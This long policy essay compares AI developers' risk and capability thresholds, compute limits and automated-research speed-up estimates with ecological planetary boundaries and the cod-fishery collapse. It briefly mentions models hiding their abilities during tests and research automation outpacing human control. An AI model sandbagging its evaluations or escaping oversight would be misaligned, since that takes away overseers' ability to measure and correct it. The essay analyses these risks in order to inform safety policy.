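At the 2024 Seoul summit, companies promised governments something close to a risk threshold. They agreed to state the level at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless adequately reduced, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep the risks below that level. As written, this is a hard cap with no exception for cost. Most companies set capability thresholds instead, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found conditions for halting development in only eight of 12 policies. Stelling and colleagues list six other companies that signed but published no framework, including Mistral and Zhipu. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba neither signed the commitments nor published a framework.

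Laws mostly start from a different quantity, *training compute*, which is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is commonly estimated by multiplying the model's parameters by the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in its training data, and then by six. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens needs about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. This is above the 10²⁵ threshold at which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", but below the 10²⁶ threshold used by California and New York.

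Compute is a convenient control variable because a developer can calculate it before training starts, when the model's abilities cannot yet be tested. But it is a poor guide to danger because training methods improve. If they become three times as efficient each year, then after two years a developer needs only about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations to get what once took 10²⁶. A fixed limit would therefore let through more capable models every year. Compute is better for deciding which developers must test their models than for deciding which models are dangerous.

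After that filter, lawmakers leave the thresholds to the companies. The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, is one way for developers to comply with the AI Act. For each major risk, a company that signs the code must define measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that its model has not reached. The company must add a safety margin that reflects the uncertainty in its tests and safeguards, and may proceed only if it finds the risk acceptable. The code does not set a minimum size for the margin.

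California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that explains how they set and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. The law covers risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It specifies a severity but no probability, and a risk threshold needs both. The state can fine a company up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, which gives the company a reason to keep its thresholds vague. New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach and defines catastrophe in much the same way.

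### Stricter designs

If-then commitments let a developer that reaches a threshold continue once it has added the required protection, but some critics want red lines that a developer may not cross whatever safeguards it adds. In September 2025, more than 200 scientists, politicians and other public figures signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do or that people must never use it for. Its examples include control of nuclear weapons and systems that copy themselves without permission.

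The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in the US Congress in September 2026, would put a hard cap on AI development. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits. Banning precursors creates a safety margin, since developers would have to stop before they reached superintelligence. The magazine *Reason* objected in November that the bill would criminalize AI that exists today. If so, the bill's backers must show that the danger is close enough to justify giving up systems people already use. The bill has not become law.

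Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction, criticised the testing that if-then commitments depend on. In a 2024 paper, *Declare and Justify*, they argued that a passing result is reassuring only if the developer has thought of every important threat, the test tasks resemble the real ones, and the testers have drawn out everything the model can do. If each assumption independently had an 80 per cent chance of being true, all three would hold only about half the time. They propose that regulators halt development when a test reveals danger or when a developer cannot justify its assumptions.

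They think that many of these assumptions cannot be well justified today, so a strict version of their rule would stop the most advanced work now. A defender of the frameworks could object that this treats ignorance as proof of danger, but developers that continue are treating it as evidence of safety and asking everyone else to bear the risk. The argument makes a good case for requiring companies to publish their assumptions, but it supports halting only if the possible harm outweighs what people would lose by waiting.

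In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested limits that no developer would cross until people had become measurably better at understanding and monitoring AI, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. He would base them partly on *perplexity*, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Pachocki expects important new abilities when its logarithm falls to about 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know which ones.

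Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, objects that error per token isn't comparable between companies, because they split text into different numbers of tokens. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total error of 700 units. A model that splits the passage into 1,000 tokens scores 0.70, while one that splits it into 1,250 scores 0.56 and looks far more advanced. Dividing the total error by the number of characters instead would fix this. Showing that a particular score corresponds to a particular danger is harder, but the proposal doesn't depend on it. The proposal relies on the idea that surprising abilities come with better prediction, so a limit could guard against dangers that nobody has yet thought to test for.

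### A common cyber threshold with numbers

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* tries to replace vague wording with a minimum that every company would share and outsiders could check. It starts with an estimate that cyber-attacks cause $500 billion of harm worldwide each year, and divides this among types of attacker. For each type, it estimates how much a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview (April 2026) would increase the number of attacks and their chance of success.

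By this calculation, public access to such a model would add far more than $1 billion of expected harm a year. To stay below that limit, a developer would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5 per cent of what public release would give them, which implies that public release would add roughly $67 billion of harm. If the worldwide total were only $100 billion, the low end of the estimate, the added harm would be about $13 billion, still well over the limit. The conclusion about public release is therefore fairly reliable, but the 1.5 per cent is much less so, because the researchers chose most of the other inputs themselves. They also took the $1 billion limit from SB 53, which applies it to a single incident rather than a year's total.

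The proposed threshold is based on a test rather than on these dollar figures. The test gives a model 100 million tokens to complete a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. No model released before 2026 completed the attack. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in two of ten attempts and Mythos Preview in six of ten, although both averaged 22 steps. The lowest limit is any success rate distinguishable from zero on the test. Higher limits would cover finding unknown flaws without help and breaking into well-defended targets.

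To keep one lucky run from deciding the result, the paper requires the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero. But a single success is always enough to meet it with the kind of interval the paper specifies, so the requirement adds no protection. The number of trials matters more, because a model that succeeds one time in ten has a 35 per cent chance of failing ten attempts in a row. A limit set at the cautious end of the uncertainty would use the upper end of the interval, so the developer would have to show that success is rare. For the developer to be 95 per cent confident that the success rate is below 5 per cent, the model would have to fail 59 attempts in a row.

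The paper found too little evidence to set a number for biology. For automated research, it proposes measuring the usual rate of AI progress and checking whether a new model breaks the trend. This approach fits the wording of all three companies. Models had already crossed the paper's lowest cyber limit when the proposal appeared in July 2026, just as carbon dioxide had passed 350 ppm before anyone proposed that level as a boundary.

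### What is missing compared with planetary boundaries

Rockström and colleagues chose a process, chose a control variable, estimated the range in which the danger point might lie, and set the limit at the low end. AI developers have mostly done the first step. They name the threats they watch, though Stelling and colleagues found that most give little reason for leaving others out and that none has a real procedure for discovering new ones. OpenAI sets a limit for a threat only if the threat is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or impossible to remedy. Requiring a threat to be measurable could exclude a danger because nobody has a good test for it. Rockström and colleagues listed two of their nine processes before they could quantify limits for them. OpenAI similarly lists poorly understood risks, such as models that hide their abilities in tests, under what The Decoder's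 *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* describes as "Research Categories".

The frameworks are vague about the control variable. In its first policy, Anthropic relied on tests it specified in advance. In 2024 it switched to requiring a broader argument that a model was far enough from each threshold, because its best tests changed too often for its board to approve them beforehand. This lets evaluators use better tests, but outsiders have no fixed scale for tracking how close a model is to a threshold. By contrast, anyone can look up the concentration of carbon dioxide and compare it with the 350 ppm boundary.

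None of the three frameworks gives a range for the danger point. Google defines its critical levels as the minimum abilities a model needs to cause severe harm, so each level is a single estimate of the danger point with no margin for error. Google also sets lower "alert thresholds" to catch a model approaching a critical level before the next full test. These allow for growth in ability between tests, but not for the possibility that severe harm starts at a lower level of ability than Google thinks. Google may also raise an alert threshold if it is triggered by a model that still seems far from the critical level.

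Anthropic's 2023 policy included a numerical margin of this kind, a sixfold buffer in *effective compute*, which combines computing power with better methods. The policy also called for tests after every fourfold increase, so a model just short of the warning level could grow fourfold before its next test and still have a factor of 1.5 to spare. Anthropic dropped the fixed buffer in 2024, saying the science of testing was too immature to determine its size precisely. Rockström and colleagues published a number for nitrogen even though they knew less about it. A rough buffer would have been easy to criticize, but it would also have given critics a definite number to improve.

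Developers could add the missing steps without waiting for precise science. Suppose biosecurity experts, asked about the plan-writing trial, thought the danger of a real attack would rise sharply somewhere between a twofold and a fivefold improvement in scores. The cautious limit would be twofold, and Claude Opus 4, with a 2.5-fold improvement, would have crossed it. A company could still choose threefold, but it would have to publish the range and defend accepting the extra risk.

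## Whether there is a real danger point to stay away from

A developer that publishes a range for the danger point assumes that harm rises sharply somewhere within it. If harm grows steadily instead, there is no such point. People would still have to set a limit based on how much harm they accept, and they might mistake everything below it for safe.

When the planetary boundaries first appeared in 2009, the biogeochemist William Schlesinger thought the phosphorus limit, at ten times the natural flow, was too lenient and would allow "pernicious, slow and diffuse degradation to persist nearly indefinitely", according to Scientific American's *Grappling with the Anthropocene*. David Molden of the International Water Management Institute also objected that the freshwater limit let people increase their water use by more than half, though the Aral Sea was already drying up and seven major rivers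 no longer reached the sea. In Time (2009), the journalist Bryan Walsh worried that policymakers would think they could safely pollute up to a boundary.

A limit on the level at any one time works badly when damage adds up. A bridge that easily bears one 24-tonne lorry may still wear out after a million of them. The physicist Myles Allen suggested limiting the total carbon that people ever emit to a trillion tonnes, so that every tonne would count towards the limit.

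### What ecologists find when they look for thresholds

In 2020 the marine ecologist Helmut Hillebrand and his colleagues tested whether ecosystems commonly have sharp thresholds. They gathered 36 datasets, with 4,601 measurements of how natural communities respond to pressures such as warming, fertiliser and the loss of species. The measurements came from field studies that other researchers had already pooled. Many of the experiments applied more pressure than ecosystems have yet faced in nature.

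The team first checked whether responses changed as the pressure rose, and found that they did in 23 of the 36 datasets. Next, they looked for a jump in how much responses varied, which should appear when some ecosystems have crossed a threshold and others have not. Variation changed significantly in eight datasets, but only three of these fitted a threshold: mammals under changing land use, corals under warming, and microbial respiration under fertiliser. Finally, they looked for responses that fell into two separate groups, as they would if ecosystems flipped between two states, and found none.

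They did find some large responses even to weak pressure. Hillebrand concluded in idw's *Are tipping points suitable concepts for developing environmental policies?* (2020) that people who wait for clear tipping points "risk overlooking the small gradual changes which sum up to a shifting baseline". He used "shifting baseline" to mean that people gradually forget what a healthy ecosystem looked like.

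Pooled data can hide thresholds, however. Suppose a county has 20 bridges, which collapse at 41 tonnes, 42 tonnes and so on up to 60. Each bridge falls suddenly, but the share that has fallen rises smoothly, by five percentage points for every extra tonne. An analyst who saw only the county's total would find no threshold. Hillebrand's team found the same problem in simulations, where modest variation between cases hid thresholds they had built into the data. Their result is therefore strong evidence that managers can rarely locate a threshold from data like these, but weak evidence that a particular lake doesn't have one.

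The experiments also rarely lasted more than a few dozen generations of the organisms involved. Sediment records cover much longer periods. The studies discussed in *Measuring components of ecological resilience in long-term ecological datasets* found several cases in which past ecosystems reorganised after outside conditions changed. Ecologists have also documented abrupt local changes in living memory, such as clear lakes turning murky and coastal waters losing their oxygen.

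### Whether the whole land surface can tip

Brook, Ellis and colleagues (2013), in *Does the terrestrial biosphere have planetary tipping points?*, accept that local ecosystems can tip. As people clear a habitat, animal numbers at first fall roughly in proportion. In some landscapes, once only 10 to 30 per cent of the habitat is left, the patches become too small and too far apart, and populations collapse.

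But many local collapses produce a sudden global one only if they happen together or set each other off. The county's bridges would all fall together if they had the same design and carried the same load, or if each collapse diverted traffic onto the next bridge. Brook and colleagues argue that land ecosystems mostly meet neither condition. Different ecosystems may change at different temperatures. Some models show the Amazon rainforest drying into savanna at 3 to 4°C of warming, while northern forests might change at somewhere between 3 and 5°C. Warming and rainfall also change by different amounts in different places, and oceans and mountains keep most species from spreading the damage. The combined change across the world's land ecosystems should therefore be fairly smooth.

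They acknowledge exceptions. Farms in the western United States fed migrating snow geese so well that the growing flocks damaged Arctic ecosystems thousands of kilometres away. Coral reefs seem to have vanished suddenly around the world about 200 million years ago, probably because the oceans became warmer and more acidic. Lenton and Williams (2013), in *On the Origin of Planetary-Scale Tipping Points*, likewise conclude that global tipping points have been rare. They place these tipping points in the Earth system as a whole, where air, oceans and living things affect one another, rather than in weakly connected ecosystems. They add that evolutionary innovations set off some past global transformations.

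The evidence for a danger point is therefore much better for ice sheets than for the number of species on land, but boundaries for the two can look equally well supported when they appear on the same chart.

### A dispute about what a boundary is

The ecologists Montoya, Donohue and Pimm (2018) attacked the biodiversity boundary on these grounds in *Planetary Boundaries for Biodiversity*, arguing that nobody had explained how a certain rate of extinction would make the planet collapse. Polynesians wiped out so many species after reaching Hawaii that even the global extinction rate for that decade would have been exceptional, but no global collapse followed. The ecologists also objected that Johan Rockström had described the 1989 collapse of Newfoundland's cod fishery as "a very precise tipping point" for the whole planet. Fishing crews had landed about 300,000 tonnes a year for decades and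 then more than three times as much in the 1960s, after which the stock declined. Montoya and colleagues considered this ordinary local overfishing.

They also saw a moral hazard. If nobody can say exactly what a "safe operating space" is, people may assume that any use of nature within it is harmless. If scientists announce that the world has passed a tipping point and nothing obvious happens, people may conclude that they can carry on as before, and may stop trusting the scientists.

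Rockström and two co-authors replied to the critique in *A fundamental misrepresentation of the Planetary Boundaries framework* (2017), published by the Stockholm Resilience Centre. They wrote that a boundary is not a tipping point, and that they assumed most of the nine processes, biodiversity among them, had no global tipping point. They had included biodiversity because living things help to regulate the climate, water and nutrients. Montoya, Donohue and Pimm responded in *Why a Planetary Boundary, If It Is Not Planetary* that they still struggled to distinguish boundaries, tipping points and safe operating spaces. Rockström, Richardson and Steffen answered in *A doubly frustrating exchange* (2018) that they had defined all these terms carefully. Pimm, Davies and Gittleman have since argued in *Science Advances* that the ever-changing biodiversity boundaries will harm conservation on the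 ground.

Rockström and his co-authors were right that, in 2009, they had already said they knew of no global danger point for several processes. But they had also justified the whole framework by pointing to danger points that exist whatever people prefer, so it was easy to misread them. *Thresholds of biodiversity and ecosystem function in a forest ecosystem undergoing dieback*, a paper from outside the dispute, also describes the concept as depending on ecological thresholds. Their defence also creates a problem, because if ten times the natural rate of extinction isn't near a danger point, defenders of that limit must explain why losing species at nine times the natural rate is acceptable.

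Neither side had much evidence about moral hazard, the risk that people will use up whatever room a limit leaves. Montoya and colleagues cited Europe, where advice to avoid a tipping point in timber production led to thinning and planting that endangered old forests. That example shows that a badly chosen goal can do damage, but it doesn't demonstrate moral hazard. Rockström and his co-authors cited the ozone layer, where the world crossed the boundary in the 1980s, came back and stayed within it. But governments achieved this by phasing out the harmful chemicals, not by allowing as much damage as the boundary permitted. The British rule for workplace risks offers one way to avoid this problem, because employers must keep reducing a risk even after it falls below the limit.

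### What a limit is for when harm is gradual

Montoya and colleagues themselves praised the international targets of protecting 17 per cent of land and 10 per cent of the ocean, which are not danger points either. Rockström and his co-authors asked why people would relax after reaching a planetary boundary but not after reaching those targets. It was a good question, and it narrows the dispute, because both sides accept round numbers as goals. The critics mainly want numbers that a manager can measure and act on.

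*Ecological thresholds, uncertainty and decision making*, by the economist Pannell (2012), adds that a sharp threshold in an unknown place is much like a smooth slope for a decision maker, because the expected damage can rise steadily in both cases. Pannell concludes that people who take the uncertainty seriously may choose more measured action than if they saw the matter as black and white.

When damage rises gradually, people can notice the small early harms and correct course, but with a hidden threshold they may see no harm until it is too late. Two policymakers who expect the same average damage should therefore prepare differently if only one of them fears a threshold. That policymaker has less reason to be reassured when nothing has gone wrong so far.

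### One AI capability level, many levels of risk

What a model can do also depends on how people use it. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, point to the wording of instructions, the tools people connect and the other software a model works with. They report that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems. In their risk modelling, Jackson and colleagues therefore assess a whole system, including its tools and interfaces, rather than the model alone.

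Even a system with known abilities doesn't carry a fixed amount of risk. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, propose estimating that risk with a *Bayesian network*, a diagram of linked causes whose probabilities analysts update as evidence arrives. They apply it to phishing, in which criminals send messages that trick people into giving away passwords or other secrets. AI can make such messages more convincing, more personal and more numerous, but it can also help to block them. The table shows the basic reasoning with invented figures:

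| Situation | Messages sent | Get past filters | Fool the reader | Stolen password works | Break-ins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the model | 1 million | 5% | 2% | 10% | 100 |
| Model released, nothing else changes | 1 million | 10% | 6% | 10% | 600 |
| Criminals also send more messages | 5 million | 10% | 6% | 10% | 3,000 |
| Model released, companies improve their logins | 1 million | 10% | 6% | 1% | 60 |

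The model has the same abilities in the last three rows, but the number of break-ins ranges from 60 to 3,000. The last row has fewer break-ins than before the model existed. A full network would also allow for links between the columns, since a company with good filters probably has good login protection too.

Attackers' skill matters as well. In early 2025 a criminal with little technical skill used an AI coding agent to steal data from 17 organisations in a month and demand ransoms of up to $500,000. Later that year, Anthropic found that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used AI for 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work in a spying campaign. The criminal mainly gained skill, while the state group, which presumably had skilled staff already, gained speed and labour. A test of how much a model helps beginners would miss most of its value to the state group. In its framework, Microsoft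 accordingly considers attackers at several skill levels.

The risk a model adds also depends on what is already available. Amazon counts only the help its model gives beyond other public research and tools. Magic, a smaller AI company, sets one of its thresholds at a tenfold cut in what it costs an expert to find a new software flaw. Suppose a developer combines the two rules, and finding a flaw costs £100,000 at first. Its first model cuts the cost to £40,000, its second to £16,000 and its third to £6,400. Each model cuts the cost only 2.5-fold compared with the tools available before it, so none crosses the threshold, though together they cut it almost 16-fold. This is a shifting baseline of the kind Hillebrand warned about. A developer can avoid it by comparing every model with the tools available in one fixed year.

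Schlesinger's complaint applies most directly to harms such as fraud, which can grow a little every month without any disaster. OpenAI sets limits only for severe harms that are sudden or impossible to remedy, so those limits probably exclude most fraud. Meta, however, has a threshold for widespread economic damage from automated scams.

### How gradual progress could still produce a danger point

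A steady improvement in ability can make the success rate rise steeply when a task has many steps. In a 32-step cyber-attack where a single failure ends the attempt, a model that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time would succeed about 3 per cent of the time. At 95 per cent per step it would succeed 19 per cent of the time, and at 99 per cent, 72 per cent. The rise is steep but has no sudden jump, and defenders can lower the success rate again by adding a step that attackers find hard.

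Automated AI research is a better candidate for a true danger point, because it could feed on itself. Suppose human researchers make one unit of progress a year, and each unit improves AI enough for it to produce another *r* units soon afterwards. Those lead to *r*² more, and so on. As long as *r* is below 1, total progress per year is

1 + *r* + *r*² + … = 1/(1 − *r*)

If *r* is 0.5, progress is twice as fast as with human work alone. At 0.8 it is five times as fast, and at 0.9 it is ten times as fast. Once *r* reaches 1, the sum has no limit, and progress would sustain itself until something else held it back, such as a shortage of chips. So even if AI gets better at research at a steady pace, its effect on progress could grow faster and faster.

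In this simple model, Anthropic's threshold of doubled progress corresponds roughly to an *r* of 0.5, and OpenAI's fivefold speed-up to 0.8. Both are below the danger point, but OpenAI's leaves a much smaller margin. Raising *r* by another 0.1 takes progress from 2 to 2.5 times the human rate at Anthropic's threshold, and from 5 to 10 times at OpenAI's.

Nobody knows whether *r* will reach 1. Good ideas may become harder to find, and experiments need computing power and time however clever the researcher is. Either could make *r* fall as progress continues, so that research speeds up for a while and then settles down. Fast progress also isn't harmful in itself, but it becomes dangerous if models gain abilities faster than people can test them, build defences or keep control. Still, the loop is specific enough to take seriously, and the possible loss is large enough to justify a limit well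 before *r* reaches 1. No fixed level of model ability would mark the danger point, because the same model would produce a higher *r* in a company with more chips.

AI also fits the conditions for a widespread sudden change better than land ecosystems do. A popular model runs as millions of identical copies, so a new ability or a hidden flaw appears in all of them at once, and the internet connects them across every continent. The defences around them differ, which should spread some of the harm out over time.

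### Two ways in which AI differs from ecology

Earth scientists can set a limit without locating a danger point because they can use the Holocene as a baseline. Farming and cities developed during its roughly 10,000 years of fairly stable conditions, so staying close to those conditions is a reasonable precaution even if nobody knows what lies beyond them. AI has no comparable period. Models' abilities have kept rising, and people have lived with any given level for a few years at most, which is too short for slow harms to appear. Setting the limit at today's models would mean choosing whatever level AI had reached when someone proposed a limit.

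The history of the harm can partly substitute for the history of the technology. People have decades of experience with fraud losses, and a much longer history in which nobody has deliberately started a pandemic that killed millions. A risk threshold could use those records as its reference state, but a capability threshold could not, because they include no comparable AI models.

The other difference is that safeguards, such as screening conversations, can lower AI risk without changing the measured capability. A developer can therefore reasonably cross a capability threshold if its safeguards are good enough. Sea walls can limit the damage from crossing the carbon dioxide boundary, but they cannot stop the extra gas from trapping heat while it stays in the air.

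Safeguards can also disappear faster than carbon dioxide can build up. If someone steals a model's weights and publishes them, the developer's filters no longer protect anyone, and nobody can recall all the copies. The risk jumps although the model's abilities haven't changed. For a model that is dangerous without safeguards, losing control of the weights is a real and irreversible danger point, and no capability test would detect it. The tests can still show how much harm would become possible after a theft, and so how well the developer needs to protect the weights.

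## Whether a crossing can be detected in time

A limit protects people only if somebody notices in time that they are approaching it or have crossed it. In the 1980s Canada managed its northern cod with a cautious fishing rule, a yearly survey and a staff of biologists. It still let boats catch far too many fish, because it greatly overestimated the stock for most of the decade.

### How Canada overestimated its northern cod

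Northern cod live off Labrador and eastern Newfoundland. After Canada extended its fishing zone to 200 nautical miles in 1977, its fisheries department aimed to limit the annual catch to about a fifth of the fishable stock, so the stock could recover from the heavy catches of the 1960s. To turn that share into a quota in tonnes, the department had to know how many cod were in the sea.

Its biologists used catch records to estimate how many cod had been alive in past years. Once almost every cod that hatched in 1970, for example, had died, they could add up the catches from that year's brood at each age, allow for about 18 per cent of the fish dying of other causes each year, and work out how many had been alive in 1975. They had no such total for broods still in the sea, so the method gave good estimates for ten years ago and poor ones for the current year, which mattered for the quota.

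To fill the gap, the biologists used two other measures. One was an autumn survey by research ship, but cod are so unevenly distributed that the results varied widely, and the 1986 result was unusually high. The other was the commercial trawlers' catch per hour. Trawler crews kept getting better at finding fish, and cod still gathered in dense shoals as their numbers fell. If a stock halves but the remaining fish crowd into half the area, a skipper who knows where to go catches as much per hour as before, and a biologist who relies on the catch rate misses the decline.

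A fishing quota based on an overestimate does more damage each year. Suppose a stock weighs 500,000 tonnes, and whatever the boats leave grows by a quarter before the next season. Taking a fifth each year is safe, because the remaining 400,000 tonnes grows back to 500,000. But if biologists think the stock weighs a million tonnes, they set the quota at 200,000. If steady catch rates keep their estimate at a million, the real stock drops to 375,000 tonnes after one season, 219,000 after two and 23,000 after three.

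In the mid-1980s, catches fell for crews who fished close to shore. They used fixed traps and nets and waited for the cod to come to them, so better sonar didn't help them. Their association hired three biologists, Derek Keats, Don Steele and John Green, who concluded in 1986 that the department was overestimating the stock. The department had reason to doubt this, because cold water can also keep cod away from the shore.

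In early 1989, with several more years of survey results, the department's biologists concluded that boats had been taking at least twice the intended share. To keep to the rule, the government would have had to cut the quota from 266,000 tonnes to about 125,000. It set the quota at 235,000 instead and lowered it slowly until the autumn survey of 1991 found far fewer cod. The government closed the fishery in July 1992, which put about 30,000 people out of work. The closure was supposed to last two years, but the commercial fishery didn't reopen until 2024.

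Jeffrey Hutchings and Ransom Myers, who studied the collapse soon afterwards, blamed overfishing. Other biologists thought that unusually cold water and a shortage of food also killed many cod around 1991. If so, the department's method had a second flaw, because it assumed that natural deaths stayed at 18 per cent a year.

### Indicators that lag

A *lagging indicator* changes only some time after the thing people use it to track. Backward counts of cod are one example, and the indicators for two of the best-known environmental limits also lag.

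The boundary for ocean acidification is 80 per cent of the pre-industrial level of aragonite saturation. In 2023 Earth scientists still placed the sea just inside it. In 2025 Helen Findlay of Plymouth Marine Laboratory and her colleagues judged that the average surface ocean had already entered the uncertainty range around the boundary by 2020. They used a better estimate of pre-industrial conditions, which matters because the boundary is a ratio. If the saturation level is 2.8 today, a pre-industrial level of 3.44 means that 81 per cent is left, but a pre-industrial level of 3.55 means that only 79 per cent is left and the sea has crossed the boundary.

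The five-year delay probably did little harm by itself. Seawater chemistry changes slowly, and governments already had other reasons to cut carbon dioxide emissions.

The Paris Agreement's goal of 1.5°C concerns long-term warming. Scientists usually measure this as an average over 20 years, because natural swings such as El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific, can make a single year hot. The World Meteorological Organization put 2024 at about 1.55°C above the average for 1850 to 1900, but one such year doesn't mean the world has missed the goal. If the world warms steadily by 0.25°C a decade, the average of the past 20 years is 0.25°C below the current temperature, so when the average reaches 1.5°C, the current temperature will be about 1.75°C.

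Climate scientists have suggested ways to detect a crossing sooner. In 2023 Richard Betts of the UK Met Office and his colleagues proposed averaging the last ten years of measurements with a forecast for the next ten. In 2025 Emanuele Bevacqua and his colleagues examined lower warming levels that the world had already passed, such as 1°C. The first single year above each level had always fallen within the first 20-year period whose average reached it. If that pattern holds, the world is probably already in the 20-year period that will average 1.5°C. Both methods give an earlier answer but are more likely to be wrong.

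### Anthropic's threshold for automated research

There is a similar delay in measuring the pace of AI progress. Suppose an index of AI ability has been rising by 10 points a year and speeds up to 20. After three months, the index is only 2.5 points above the old trend. If each model's score could be wrong by 3 points, nobody can tell yet that the pace has changed, and the difference takes most of a year to become obvious.

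One of Anthropic's two tests for automated research depends on such a trend. The test requires Anthropic to "observe or expect" progress at double the rate it would see without much help from AI, and at double the fastest rate it sustained without such help over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and further acceleration must seem likely. Like Betts's forecast, the word "expect" lets the company act before the trend is clear.

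In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. This first assessment relied heavily on a staff survey. METR (2026) reviewed the argument and agreed with the conclusion, but mostly because of evidence that had appeared since, and it found Anthropic's own evidence inadequate. The survey sample was small, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no" and overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. METR asked for more leading indicators, which change before the pace of progress does.

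METR had good reason to distrust surveys. In a trial it ran in early 2025, experienced programmers believed AI had made them about 20 per cent faster when it had made them 19 per cent slower. AI tools have improved enormously since then, so the 19 per cent figure is out of date, but people may still misjudge how AI affects their speed.

By the next risk report, in August, another source of evidence was running out. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company's best tests of research tasks had become too easy to tell its models apart. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) adds that Claude was by then writing a "large majority" of the code that went into Anthropic's products. The table shows how the assessment changed over the next three months:

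| Date in 2026 | Document | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| 14 August | Anthropic's public risk report | AI speeds up research, but by less than a factor of two |
| August | Private version of the same report | Central estimate just below two, but a figure above two is plausible |
| 26 October | Anthropic's prospectus for selling shares | The company may not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards |
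| 2 November | First amendment | This has already happened in the past, and Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 5 November | METR's review of the August report | Anthropic had plausibly crossed the threshold by 15 July |
| 9 November | Anthropic's report on its Mythos 5.2 model | The model has not met the threshold, though this is uncertain |
| 10 November | Second amendment | Anthropic has met the threshold |

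The last two entries are compatible. As Zinner explains, the report of 9 November is about a single model, while the filing of 10 November is about the company's overall pace. In the filing, Anthropic based its decision "on what we expect from future models" and its rate of progress, and contrasted this with what it had observed from current models. It also deleted a sentence saying that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. Unlike OpenAI's decision about Astra's hacking ability, Anthropic's decision isn't about any model that people can test.

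Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, so a reader who didn't read share prospectuses could easily have missed the decision. The company promised to publish more.

### How far the estimates could be wrong

The difference between "less than two" and "two" in this sequence is much smaller than the uncertainty. METR put the speed-up at 1.97, based on a leading indicator in the private version of the August report. "Less than two" was accurate for that number, but *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports METR's suggestion that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Brinsa also quotes the private version, in which Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low but found it "plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

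In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low. METR didn't claim to know that Anthropic had crossed the threshold in July, and according to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it hadn't by then.

METR did that review as part of a larger assessment, for which it spent 11 weeks, from August to October, examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, give its main finding: Anthropic seemed to have made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before. That matches the policy's definition of a doubling almost word for word. But the size of the speed-up depends on how one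 measures it:

| Basis for the estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis of an index that combines many benchmarks | 1.9 (range 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index with other assumptions about how hard the tasks are | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| The same kind of analysis with other companies' models included | 1.4 |
| Rates that would not have surprised METR | 1.3 to 3 |

The figure of 1.4 comes from Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). Brinsa reports that most alternative assumptions about difficulty fitted the data about equally well, so the data can't show which is right.

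The baseline is a problem here, as it was for ocean acidification. METR compared the past year with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, part of which was slow for Anthropic, and a slow baseline makes later progress look faster. The policy's threshold is double the *fastest* sustained rate. If that rate was 20 per cent above the average for the baseline period, progress at 1.9 times the average would be only about 1.6 times the fastest rate, well short of the threshold.

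The estimates have risen as newer models entered the data. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, traces them from at least 1.5 in late September to 1.7 in a later Anthropic report and then to METR's 1.9. He also points out that the unreleased models make it hard to believe the trend hasn't changed, though anyone looking only at released models can still argue that it hasn't, apart from one jump. The cod biologists' estimates also moved in one direction as more years of data came in, which suggests that the latest AI estimate may still be too low.

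### What the speed-up consists of

Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the threshold had already been crossed by early November. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Her more useful point for detection is that the pace of progress comes at the end of a chain, and changes earlier in the chain have to be much larger than the change in pace they produce.

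The policy's example of doubled progress, an 81-fold gain in a year instead of a ninefold one, shows why. The ninefold gain comes from tripling both computing power and the efficiency of methods. If computing power still only triples, methods must become 27 times as efficient. That takes three triplings in a year instead of one, so methods must improve at three times the usual rate. Cotra estimates two to three times the usual rate, to allow for some uncertainty.

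Better methods come from researchers' work and from computing power for experiments. If both matter about equally and only the work speeds up, its speedup must be the square of the speedup in methods, so methods that improve two to three times faster require work that goes four to nine times faster. Cotra raises this to about ten because good ideas become harder to find. In an informal poll in October, Anthropic's staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. The match is suggestive, but METR treated the poll as very loose evidence, and its 2025 trial showed that such impressions can be far from the truth.

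If Cotra's arithmetic is roughly right, researchers' speed would give much earlier warning than the pace of progress. A company would see its researchers working two or three times faster while overall progress had barely changed. To measure that speedup, it could randomly assign tasks to be done with or without AI, as METR did in 2025, which would work better than a poll.

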